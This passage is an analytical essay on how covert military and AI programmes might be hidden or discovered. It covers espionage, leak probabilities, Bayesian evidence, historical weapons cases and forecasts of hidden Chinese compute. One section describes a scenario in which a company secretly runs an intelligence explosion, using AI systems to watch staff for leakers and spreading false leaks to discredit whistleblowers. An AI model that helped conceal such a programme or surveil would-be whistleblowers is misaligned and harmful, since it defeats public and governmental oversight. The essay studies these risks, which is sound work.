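Intelligence services can also intercept messages, and Scher suggests that they trace payments to find hiring or rentals of AI chips. Research is hard to do without written records, so a programme usually produces notes, code and experiment records that someone could steal. Even so, Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than past nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much physical space.

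AI is changing espionage in ways that help both sides. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher who used to recruit agents for the CIA, argues that human sources will become more valuable. He expects AI to make technical spying cheap enough for everyone that it gives no state much of an edge, and to flood the world with false information that only a trusted source can correct. He also thinks many people who work on AI are unusually approachable because they have doubts about what they are building. Some may care far more about whether AI is built safely than about which country wins.

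Meeting such a person is becoming more dangerous. Mulligan describes security services that follow every suspected spy with cameras, face recognition and small drones, and use software to find a brief street encounter in months of recordings. This surveillance would help protect a hidden programme in a heavily watched city. No system can investigate everyone who drops a paper cup in case it contains a message, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer.

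False informants may be just as much of a problem. Someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a secret AI programme, keep the story consistent for years and forge supporting documents. Until recently, convincing forgeries usually required the help of an intelligence service. Mulligan adds that many officers wouldn't recognise valuable technical information about AI, and such officers might be easy to fool. His article is mainly about what spies should do and offers little evidence of what they are doing now, and as a former recruiter of agents he may be inclined to think agents important. But fabrication is a danger even if he overrates agents, because a state that suspects a rival might act on a report about a programme that does not exist.

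### Researchers that cannot talk

If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know enough to reveal it. A state can copy an AI system thousands of times without hiring anyone, and Scher considers such systems much harder to detect than human researchers.

The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes how a company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses people in nearly every field. In this scenario, a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. These workers cannot leave the building, and the company can record their every input and output, erase their memories and question them in ways no employee would accept. The company moves the people it no longer needs to other projects so that nobody notices a wave of departures. Other AI systems watch the remaining staff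 for signs that they might talk, and each team learns only what it needs.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people and *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^(*n* × *t*)

If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking, the chance of at least one leak over three years would be 95% for 1,000 people and about 6% for 20. The 0.1% rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, when a scandal could turn a whole team against its leaders. A small team would also be made up of the most trusted people, which would reduce the risk further.

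Each member of that team would know much more, however, and a rival would need to recruit only one. The company's records of its AI workers could be even more valuable, because a hacker who copied them would have a record of the whole programme. A foreign spy also does not have to convince the public. Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project reported on it for years while it remained secret from almost everyone else.

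The essay accepts that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out about the project. The company might also need customers to help train its models, and it would need enormous amounts of computing and money, both hard to hide. The essay argues that most of the data centres would already exist and would look the same whether they served the public or a large internal workforce of AIs. An outsider might notice that a company had more chips than its customers could be using, but would have to know how much computing the public models needed. The company could raise money by continuing to sell weaker models. A government could pay for the project instead, though more officials would then have to know about it. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible, and warns that its analysis may not be rigorous.

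Most of this would be easier for a state than for a company. A state can imprison people who talk, and it doesn't have to please investors. But the argument depends on AI workers that can replace most researchers. If a programme still needs hundreds of specialists, any of them might talk.

A leak also has to be believable. The essay suggests that the public would probably dismiss an employee who announced a breakthrough, because people so often exaggerate what AI can do. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the system's research results or a large number of internal messages. Another pointed out that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one. Protected channels for whistleblowers would help only if recipients could check the reports.

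### What still has to be tested

Automation does less to hide the later stages of hardware development. Simulation can replace only some trials, because engines, materials and sensors still behave in ways that designers do not fully predict.

Soviet work on protecting ships from magnetic mines is a good example. These mines explode when they sense the magnetic field of a ship's hull. From 1936 physicists in Leningrad developed electrical windings that cancelled the field, and they tested them on models, then on the battleship *Marat* in 1938 and in further trials over the next two summers. When the team fitted its standard design to warships at Sevastopol in August 1941, Kovalchuk and colleagues write, the fields of even identical ships differed significantly, so the physicists had to measure each ship and adjust its windings individually. A simulation based on the ships' plans would have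 given identical ships the same field. A modern simulation would be much better, but it would still need measurements from real hulls, and the same is probably true of simulations of sensors for finding submarines.

Rivals can often detect tests like these. A rocket launch produces a bright flare that infrared satellites can detect, and the missile usually sends measurements to engineers by radio, which a rival may intercept. Sea trials need ships and crews. States also tend to warn aircraft and shipping to avoid a test area. A state can reduce these traces by testing under cloud, indoors or on a small scale. It can also describe a missile test as a space launch, in which case rivals would know about the test but might misjudge its purpose.

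Engineers can test some software indoors, where satellites can't see the tests. For example, they can run a targeting model on records of old battles or try a hacking tool on a copy of an opponent's network. Software that controls machines is harder to test in secret. A system for flying 80 drones together can go through millions of simulated flights, but an army will probably want to test it on 80 real drones before relying on it.

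States sometimes display their prototypes publicly. China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Foreign analysts could photograph the aircraft and estimate their size and range, but could not see how well the software flew them.

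The table lists the main traces at each stage from idea to fielding. Hardware becomes easier to see at later stages, while software may remain almost invisible until soldiers start using it.

| Stage | Traces | Who can see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | Experts leave public work; papers and patents on a subject stop | Specialists in the same field; informants |
| Experiment | Hiring, chip rentals, equipment orders, messages and research records | Procurement analysts; intelligence services that intercept messages or follow payments; staff |
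| Prototype | Orders for parts and materials; workshop activity; occasionally a public display | Suppliers and their employees; procurement analysts; anyone, if the state puts it on display |
| Test | Hardware: launches, flights and sea trials. Software: internal records, and exercises if it controls machines | Hardware: states with satellites, radar or ships nearby. Software: mainly staff and anyone who hacks the records |
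| Production | Hardware: larger factories, bulk purchases and more workers. Software: copied files and chips to run them | Hardware: satellite analysts, suppliers and customs offices. Software: technicians and chip suppliers |
| Fielding | Training, new units, exercises and changes in radio traffic | Soldiers, informants in the armed forces, and rivals watching or listening to exercises |

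## How likely a covert programme is to be found

Nobody knows what share of covert programmes rivals discover, because the total number of programmes is unknown. Some very large programmes stayed hidden for about a decade or longer, and governments have also been sure of programmes that did not exist.

### The historical record

The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in 1972. Soon after signing, it expanded its research under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The dispute was still going on in 1989, 14 years after the convention came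 into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western analysts had imagined. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Iraq hid its nuclear programme for about nine years. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists began working in secret to enrich uranium for a bomb. One method used huge electromagnets. The Americans had tried this method in the Manhattan Project and abandoned it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, but they checked only the material that Iraq had declared. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that these inspections largely missed the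 programme. It was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector told the Americans about the magnets, and inspectors photographed lorries carrying them away.

Iran was less successful at hiding Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. American officials said their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for several years. Iran claimed to have decided to build the plant in 2007, but satellite images showed construction by 2006. The plant was therefore secret from the public for at least three years, and from Western governments for less time. It did not start enriching uranium until about two years after the announcement. Analysts had good reason to watch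 Iran closely because an exile group had exposed another undeclared enrichment plant in 2002.

In the same year American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. They judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included purchases of aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for enriching uranium, and an informant known as Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The tubes were for ordinary rockets, and Curveball later admitted that he had lied. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme, but many American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The false alarm helped to start a war, and American investigators did not report until 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear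 programme in 1991. Analysts had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, which probably made them more willing to believe in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it.

The three real programmes stayed hidden for about 26 years in total, or one discovery for every nine years of hiding, which is roughly 12% a year. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, and they are biased because a programme has to be found to make the list. A programme that the state quietly closed, or that is still running, would add years of hiding without adding a discovery. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and announced this only in 1993. Other governments had long suspected it, but if its president had said nothing, historians might still be arguing about whether the weapons had existed.

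The same bias affects estimates of how often states start such programmes. Allison and Herzog list four covert nuclear efforts discovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They calculate a rate of 0.11 a year, or 0.06 without the two that began before 1991, and use this to support their assumption that one state makes an attempt about every 20 years. But these rates include only discovered programmes, so if rivals had found only half of all programmes, the true rate would be twice as high.

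A state's decision to hide a programme also depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Allison and Herzog distinguish "hiding" from "hedging", in which a state legally builds up civilian technology and puts off the decision to make a weapon. They expect more hedging when detection is good. If they are right, the covert programmes that exist are disproportionately ones whose owners had reason to think they would escape detection, so they may be harder to find than the average possible programme.

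### Combining doubtful evidence

A suspecting state will usually have several clues, each with a possible innocent explanation. An analyst can combine them using Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts with a prior, the probability of a covert programme before considering the new evidence, and adjusts it by the likelihood ratio of each clue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if a programme exists than if it does not. If 30% of states with covert programmes and 10% of innocent states would show a certain odd pattern of purchases, the ratio is 3.

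The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% prior gives odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts notice an odd pattern of purchases, then hear from an informant, and finally search satellite images and find nothing.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new clue | Odds | Probability of a programme |
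| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| Purchasing anomaly | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Informant's report | 5 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Empty satellite search | 0.5 | 0.83 | 45% |

The purchases and the informant count separately only if they are independent. Suppose the informant works for a supplier, and analysts noticed the purchases only because he told them where to look. Both clues then depend on his honesty. If the analysts count them once, with a ratio of 5, the odds are 0.11 × 5 × 0.5, or 0.28, and the probability falls from 45% to 22%. Something like this happened with Iraq. American analysts thought several sources had confirmed the mobile laboratories, but almost all the detailed reporting came from Curveball.

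The prior matters just as much. With the same three independent clues, an analyst who started at 2% would end at 13%, and one who started at 30% would end at 76%. Analysts can base a prior for nuclear weapons on a short list of past cases, but no such list exists for covert military AI, so two competent analysts could look at identical evidence and disagree about whether a programme probably exists. Writing down their priors and likelihood ratios would show where they disagree, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

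An empty search is stronger evidence against a covert programme when the search was more likely to find one. The ratio of 0.5 in the example assumes that the satellites would have found a programme half the time. Satellites have practically no chance of finding a cluster of eight chips, so the ratio is about 1 and an empty search is almost no evidence. For a giant data centre, the ratio might be 0.1.

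When analysts don't know what kind of programme they are looking for, a search that finds nothing can make one kind much less likely without making another any less likely. Suppose the 10% prior consists of a 5% chance of a giant hidden data centre, which a search would find nine times out of ten, and a 5% chance of a small laboratory, which it would never find. After an empty search, the probability of the data centre falls to 0.5%, while that of the laboratory rises slightly, to 5.2%.

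Forgery weakens the evidence from informants. A ratio of 5 might mean that an informant would report a programme in 50% of cases where one existed and 10% of cases where none did. If language models made convincing false informants common enough to raise that 10% to 25%, the ratio would fall to 2, and the final probability in the table would be 25%.

When analysts check many sites, false alarms can also outnumber real detections. If one of 250 Chinese data centres were secretly designing weapons, and analysts had a test that would flag it 80% of the time but would also flag 5% of the other sites, they should expect about 12 false alarms. Any one flagged site would have only a 6% chance of being the right one. The analysts would need further evidence, such as a report from a source inside, before they could accuse anybody.

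### Discovery over several years

A programme that survives one year of scrutiny has to survive the next one too. If the chance of discovery is *p* in every year, the chance of discovery within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

If a covert programme has a 20% chance of being found each year, the chance that it will have been found is 49% after three years and 67% after five. At the rough historical rate of 12% a year, those chances are 32% and 47%.

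These figures assume that the risk of discovery each year is independent of what happened in earlier years, which is doubtful. If satellites, informants and procurement analysts all miss a laboratory this year, it may be well hidden, in which case they will probably miss it next year too. Suppose half of all programmes are careless and run a 40% risk of discovery each year, while the other half are impossible to find. The average risk in the first year is still 20%, but the chance of discovery is only 39% within three years and 46% within five, and it can never exceed 50%.

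The chance of detection can also change as the work advances. For hardware, the annual chance should rise once testing begins, but for software it may not. A state may also discover an old programme through a new source, such as a better satellite or someone who defects after years of loyal service, as Pasechnik did.

Years without a discovery are evidence that no covert programme exists. If a programme would face a 20% risk of discovery every year, it would have a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years, so five years without a discovery reduce a 10% suspicion to 3.5%. If half of programmes are impossible to find and the rest face a 40% annual risk, the same five years reduce it only to 5.6%. A state that overrates its own intelligence services can therefore become too confident that its rival has no programme.

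### Estimates for a hidden Chinese AI project

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to track and inspect each other's AI chips. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Because China might cheat on the agreement, the group also modelled how much compute it could hide for a covert programme.

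The forecasters estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so they think there is a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate assumes competent diversion by China and competent enforcement by the United States. One published version of the estimate had a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the branch of the scenario that follows a hidden Chinese project, the forecasters assume about 500,000, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

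Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly different figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that the forecasters expect the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in giant data centres and partly because manufacturers keep records of their customers. The untraced 1.5% is just above the top of the 80% interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

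Tracing 98.5% would require governments to do much better than Epoch AI, whose database covers about 46%. Access to company records could close much of that gap, but governments would still have to find chips that have already left legal channels. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China already exceeds the compute of the scenario's hidden project. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many commercial users and will be old by 2029, but their quantity makes a diversion of this size look quite achievable.

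Hiding the chips once they are running may be harder. At the power use per H100-equivalent of Google's Omaha site and Huawei's Horinger site, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 600 to 1,050 MW, although chips made in 2029 should need less. A single site that large would be far above the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss data centres. China would have to divide the project among perhaps six to ten sites of 100 MW, each with its own staff and suppliers, or find one exceptionally good hiding place. In the scenario, the project is under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply power without a conspicuous new grid connection.

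In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that detection of a project of this size "seems very likely", though its forecasters were not certain. American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities of 80% to 95%, but the forecasters may not have meant that range. By 2040 they would be very confident that no such project existed, because they expect better lie detectors and ways for inspectors to check what an AI system is doing without seeing private data. This confidence depends on unproven technology, while the estimate of diverted chips depends more on existing records.

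The forecasters are less worried about the hidden compute than these uncertainties might suggest, because they expect the project to be slow. Alexander gives their estimate as "somewhere north of a decade" before it could produce a decisive advantage. In the scenario, the world pauses about a year short of superintelligence, yet the hidden project gets there only in about 2044. The reader who wrote to the forecasters was baffled that it would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the agreement makes everyone else's research public.

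The forecasters answered that compute drives progress and that the hidden project would have very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, which is 200 times the project's compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need two centuries to match a year of that research. The forecasters' estimate is much shorter, so they must already be allowing for substantial help from published ideas or for diminishing returns to compute. Small changes in either allowance could move their estimated date by years.

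The main disagreement is whether ideas can make up for missing chips. One critic in the same discussion thinks researchers will probably publish a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. A defender of the scenario replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. Barnett's finding that many recent innovations needed very few chips gives the critic limited support, because it concerns the number of ideas and not their value, and the most valuable ones could be those that work only on large clusters. Neither side has shown how much of the total improvement came from ideas that needed few chips.

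Another reader assumed that simulating a human brain takes a million billion calculations a second, in which case the project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could simulate well over a million brains. Estimates of what a brain computes vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write the software. Still, the comparison shows that a tiny share of the world's compute could be a large amount in absolute terms. The forecasters answered that the 1.5 million figure did not allow for detection, and that ideas, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects, which is why their plan lets open computing grow and restrains new algorithms.

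How dangerous a covert project would be depends partly on how many chips the rest of the world has. The forecasters think a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give little advantage while the rest of the world openly had hundreds of millions, but could matter a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry. Cheaper training would also help a covert project. Alexander warns that once a laboratory with university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding such a laboratory.

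The forecasters had differing intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They think further work could improve the analysis significantly. They also consider hidden projects much more worrying if an agreement starts late, when AI is already doing most AI research, because less work would then remain to be done in secret.

Outside critics question whether the agreement could produce the information that the 1.4% estimate relies on. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the two states would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, as well as the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. The plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and by the project's own account many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.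 If a state left some chips out of its first declaration, later inspections of declared sites could not reveal them.

It is also unclear what would count as finding the project. In the discussion of the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essayist observes that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas recognising dangerous AI progress would depend on experts who often disagree. The forecasters' interval includes only projects that leave the United States without unambiguous evidence. American analysts without such evidence might still have something like the 45% suspicion in the earlier example, which is too high to ignore but does not prove that a project exists.

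### Whether AI helps hiders or seekers more

AI could change the odds of discovery for weapons programmes in general. Allison and Herzog study this for nuclear weapons. They think AI could help a state hide a nuclear programme by replacing some of the experts it would otherwise need, and by guiding it in making centrifuge parts that it now has to buy abroad. AI could also help others find the programme by searching satellite images and trade records for anomalies. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

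Allison and Herzog expect states that hide nuclear programmes to gain faster than those trying to detect them. Companies improve general-purpose AI for profit, and a model that is good at chemistry and engineering is useful to a bomb-maker whether or not anyone intended it. Detection methods, they argue, tend to improve in bursts after a crisis, as when the IAEA gained broader inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme. They may overstate this contrast, since commercial satellites and private researchers now improve detection too. Epoch AI's coverage of AI data centres, for example, tripled in about a year without any new treaty. Allison and Herzog also mention Montgomery's more optimistic argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is so widely used that most states will already have people who know how to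 work with it.

Their model gives hiders and seekers each a score. The hiders' score starts at 20 and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even perfect designs cannot remove the need for materials and factories. The seekers' score starts at 50 and rises in steps. If *A* is the hiders' score minus the seekers', the chance of detecting a programme is

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.4 × *A*))

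where *e* is about 2.718. The 0.1 means that there is always at least a 10% chance of detection, however good the hiders become. When the hiders are 10 points behind, the chance is 98%. When the scores are equal it is 55%, and when the hiders are 10 points ahead it is 12%. Detection therefore goes from nearly certain to unlikely over a fairly narrow range, and most of the results depend on when the hiders overtake the seekers.

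Allison and Herzog compare three speeds for the hiders, whose score at first doubles about every three years, every 25 months or every seven months. They also compare two paths for the seekers. On one, detection improves by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, much as it has in recent decades. On the other, governments invest heavily, gaining 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six as well as more reliable sensors. They run each combination twice, once with a steady 5% chance of a new covert attempt each year and once with a rate that rises up to fourfold as more states notice that they could avoid detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

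| Hiders' score doubles about every | Usual progress in detection | Heavy investment in detection | Usual progress, more states tempted | Heavy investment, more states tempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Heavy investment in detection almost eliminates the risk when hiders improve at the slowest speed, but barely reduces it at the fastest. When the hiders' score doubles every seven months, it overtakes the seekers' score after about 13 months with the usual progress in detection and about 17 months with heavy investment, a delay of only four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that at such speeds governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that, when hiders are improving quickly, achieving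 an advance in detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the advance does.

The 33% in the bottom row is low only because the model has so few attempts in it, an average of half an attempt per decade at 5% a year. Even if seekers caught only one attempt in ten, the chance of an undetected attempt would be 36%, so a figure of 33% means that detection has almost completely failed. The jump to 76% comes from assuming that more states would then try, for which Allison and Herzog admit they have no precedent.

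The paper presents the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. The scores do not measure anything observable, and the faster growth of the hiders' score is an assumption. One of the paper's checks also looks wrong. It reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts when AI advances fastest. The published equations give a reduction of only about 6%, because hiders who escaped 90% of the time would still escape 85% of the time.

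The model would need different starting scores for covert AI research. The seekers start 30 points ahead because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large plants or produces emissions that sensors can detect. Allison and Herzog note that assembling the weapon afterwards can be done in a small laboratory and is hard to observe, which is why inspectors concentrate on the material. Inspectors could look for large AI data centres in a similar way, but if a programme needs only a few chips, the seekers might start with no lead.

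## Whether discovery would come in time

Discovering a covert programme helps a rival state only if that state can still respond. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, said that effective verification meant the United States should detect any militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts the same standard for treaties on AI.

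Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, explains that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of catching significant violations early enough to offset them. The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It also wanted to catch minor violations because, even if they did no military harm, they would let the Soviet Union be seen breaking treaties at will. In practice the two standards were similar. In 1988 Nitze defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, by promising senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would notice any militarily meaningful deployment.

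A state has timely warning if it discovers a rival's covert programme early enough to respond before the rival's advantage takes effect. This test applies even though most military AI research breaks no treaty.

### The reassuring argument

There is a good case that timely warning is the normal state of affairs. It has four premises:

1. Research changes the military balance only once armed forces field the results.
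2. Fielding leaves traces.
3. Rivals see those traces early.
4. Rivals can respond in the time that remains.

All four premises are plausible for a large missile force, because the factories and flight tests it needs usually give rivals years to prepare. But the conclusion depends on all four, and different kinds of AI-aided weapon make different premises false.

### Advantages that need no production

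A cyber weapon is a program that exploits a flaw in an opponent's computers. It is ready as soon as the code works and its operators have a way into the target, so development and fielding end on practically the same day. The research still changes nothing until the weapon is fielded, but this gives rivals no extra time.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses alleged American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch, using cyber attacks and electronic warfare. North Korea could not have seen these methods from a satellite, but if it learned which flaws they exploited, it could repair those flaws and make the methods largely or entirely useless. Repairing software may take weeks, while building a new air defence system takes years. A state can therefore discover a cyber weapon very late and still have time to respond, as long as it does so before the attack.

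Software can also improve sensors that a state already owns. Pruet and colleagues' example of AI speeding up undersea sensing tenfold would probably involve new instruments, which a navy would have to build and install. But they also describe a long-standing effort to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic signal from background noise, and to combine several kinds of signal. A navy could run such software on its existing instruments, and by the next morning its fleet would detect submarines from farther away without looking any different.

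How much this matters depends on how much of the sea the navy could already watch. Software that doubled a sensor's range would quadruple the area it covers, because area grows with the square of range. A navy whose sensors covered 1% of the waters where a rival's submarines patrol would then cover 4%, while one that started at 25% might cover all of them.

American missile submarines are much closer to the first case. They have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting them would require enormous military spending, with highly uncertain results. Cote (2019) notes that fears of submarines losing their ability to hide have come and gone before, and judges the latest ones unfounded, at least from an American perspective. Better computer processing is making other detection methods more useful, such as bouncing laser light off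 a submarine or detecting the chemicals it releases. But the Naval Submarine League says these methods probably work best from uncrewed vehicles, aircraft and ships. A state would need a great many of these to search an ocean, enough that its rivals could count them.

A country whose submarines stay in a small sea, or must pass through narrow straits to leave it, has more reason to worry. The Soviet Union was in this position during the Cold War. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces followed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments, ready to attack them, according to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a policy institute in Washington. The Soviets did not learn how easy their submarines were to hear until the mid-1970s, when a spy ring led by an American naval officer, John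 Walker, told them. They had known that the United States had submarines, but not that they had been at a disadvantage for more than a decade. They then made their own submarines quieter, and Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover even some of its ability to track them.

### Upgrades that outsiders cannot see

A drone with new targeting software looks just like one with the old software. Mittelsteadt explains that AI runs invisibly and has no standard set of components to recognise it by, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a person or a program controls a given function. Satellite images might show 1,000 drones without revealing whether they need 1,000 pilots or 20.

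Soldiers still have to learn to use what they receive. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or not at all, if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Its owner can either hold exercises, which rivals may watch, or go to war with a weapon its own troops barely know. Secrecy can also keep commanders from learning what a weapon does. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players are told nothing about their own side's secret capabilities and have to trust that they work. One game designer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". A commander who knows a weapon only from such games is unlikely to plan well around it, so it may not be ready for effective use until after its official fielding date.

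The need to practise with new military software gives rivals more warning of some systems than of others. A drone swarm has to practise outdoors, where somebody might see it, but sonar operators could practise indoors on old recordings. Even the operators might notice only that more submarines appeared on the screen.

### The stealth fighter

The F-117 Nighthawk, an American attack aircraft built to be hard to detect on radar, is a useful test of whether rivals can discover a secret weapon in time to respond. The United States concealed it for years, but a surprising amount of information leaked.

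Most of the American dates below come from Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020). The exact day of the F-117A's first flight comes from Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)*, and the date of its first public showing from the Federation of American Scientists. Mahnken writes that Have Blue, the plane's experimental forerunner, flew against radars from April 1977, but its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, dates its first flight to December 1977 and is probably right.

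| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1975 | *Aviation Week* reports that the Pentagon is paying for studies of an aircraft that could escape radar |
| December 1977 | Have Blue first flies |
| November 1978 | Lockheed wins the contract for the F-117 |
| August 1980 | The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, announces that stealth technology exists |
| 18 June 1981 | The F-117 first flies |
| October 1983 | The first unit is operational |
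| November 1988 | The Pentagon reveals the aircraft |
| April 1990 | The public sees it for the first time |
| March 1999 | Serbian forces shoot one down |
| January 2010 and January 2011 | Russia's Su-57 and China's J-20, both stealth fighters, first fly |
| 2017 and 2020 | The J-20 and then the Su-57 enter service |

The Soviet Union had its first hint more than eight years before the F-117 became operational. Brown announced the technology 38 months before the aircraft became operational, saying that it "alters the military balance significantly". He did so partly to deflect criticism of the decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, but also because the F-117 would soon need budgets too large to hide easily. The Air Force also built a $200 million base for it in Nevada. Research was easier to conceal than production. Tacit Blue, another stealthy aircraft, which never went into production, flew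 135 missions between 1982 and 1985 and remained unacknowledged until 1996.

Journalists kept finding out more. *What You Don't See Is What You Get* (1986), an article that the CIA kept in its files, put the number of Lockheed's hidden stealth fighters at 50 or more, two and a half years before the Pentagon admitted to any. The figure may have been too high, since Lockheed did not deliver the last of its 59 aircraft until 1990. Soviet analysts followed this reporting closely. They often cited one aviation journalist, Bill Sweetman, according to a 1988 CIA memo described in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

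So the Soviets knew about stealth in good time, and they also understood the physics. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* judged their grasp of the theory comparable to the Americans', and Lockheed's designers had used equations published by a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. But Soviet practical results fell short of the best American work. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year, according to Mahnken. In 1988, 13 years after the first press report on stealth, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it.

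One reason is that a state can know about a weapon without knowing how to defeat it. Mahnken thinks rivals usually learn enough to build countermeasures only after the owner has used the weapon in combat, or after they have captured one or stolen its secrets. The United States also seems to have fed the Soviets misleading information about stealth. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 more than 15 years after it became operational. They used an old type of missile and clever low-technology tactics, and were helped by a good deal of luck and by the overconfidence of American planners. The Serbs reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia.

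Foreign equivalents took more than 30 years to appear, but that gap doesn't measure how long a determined superpower would need, because the Soviet Union collapsed and China started from a much poorer industrial base. In 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Stealth’ Plane Believed Spotted* reported a newsletter's unconfirmed claim that American satellites had seen a suspected Soviet stealth prototype. Even so, nearly five years after the United States fielded its stealth aircraft, the best-informed rival had neither a known counter nor a stealth aircraft in service, despite discovering the program early.

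### Knowing about a weapon and not responding

A state may also fail to respond for political reasons. In his 1961 article "After Detection — What?", Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detecting a violation matters less than the political and military consequences that follow, which decide whether the violator gains (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The same issue of the journal lists three tests a treaty must pass to be effectively verifiable, one of which is that timely remedies are available. Woolf reports that many Cold War analysts expected the United States not to respond even to violations it had detected, because it would lack either the forces or the political will.

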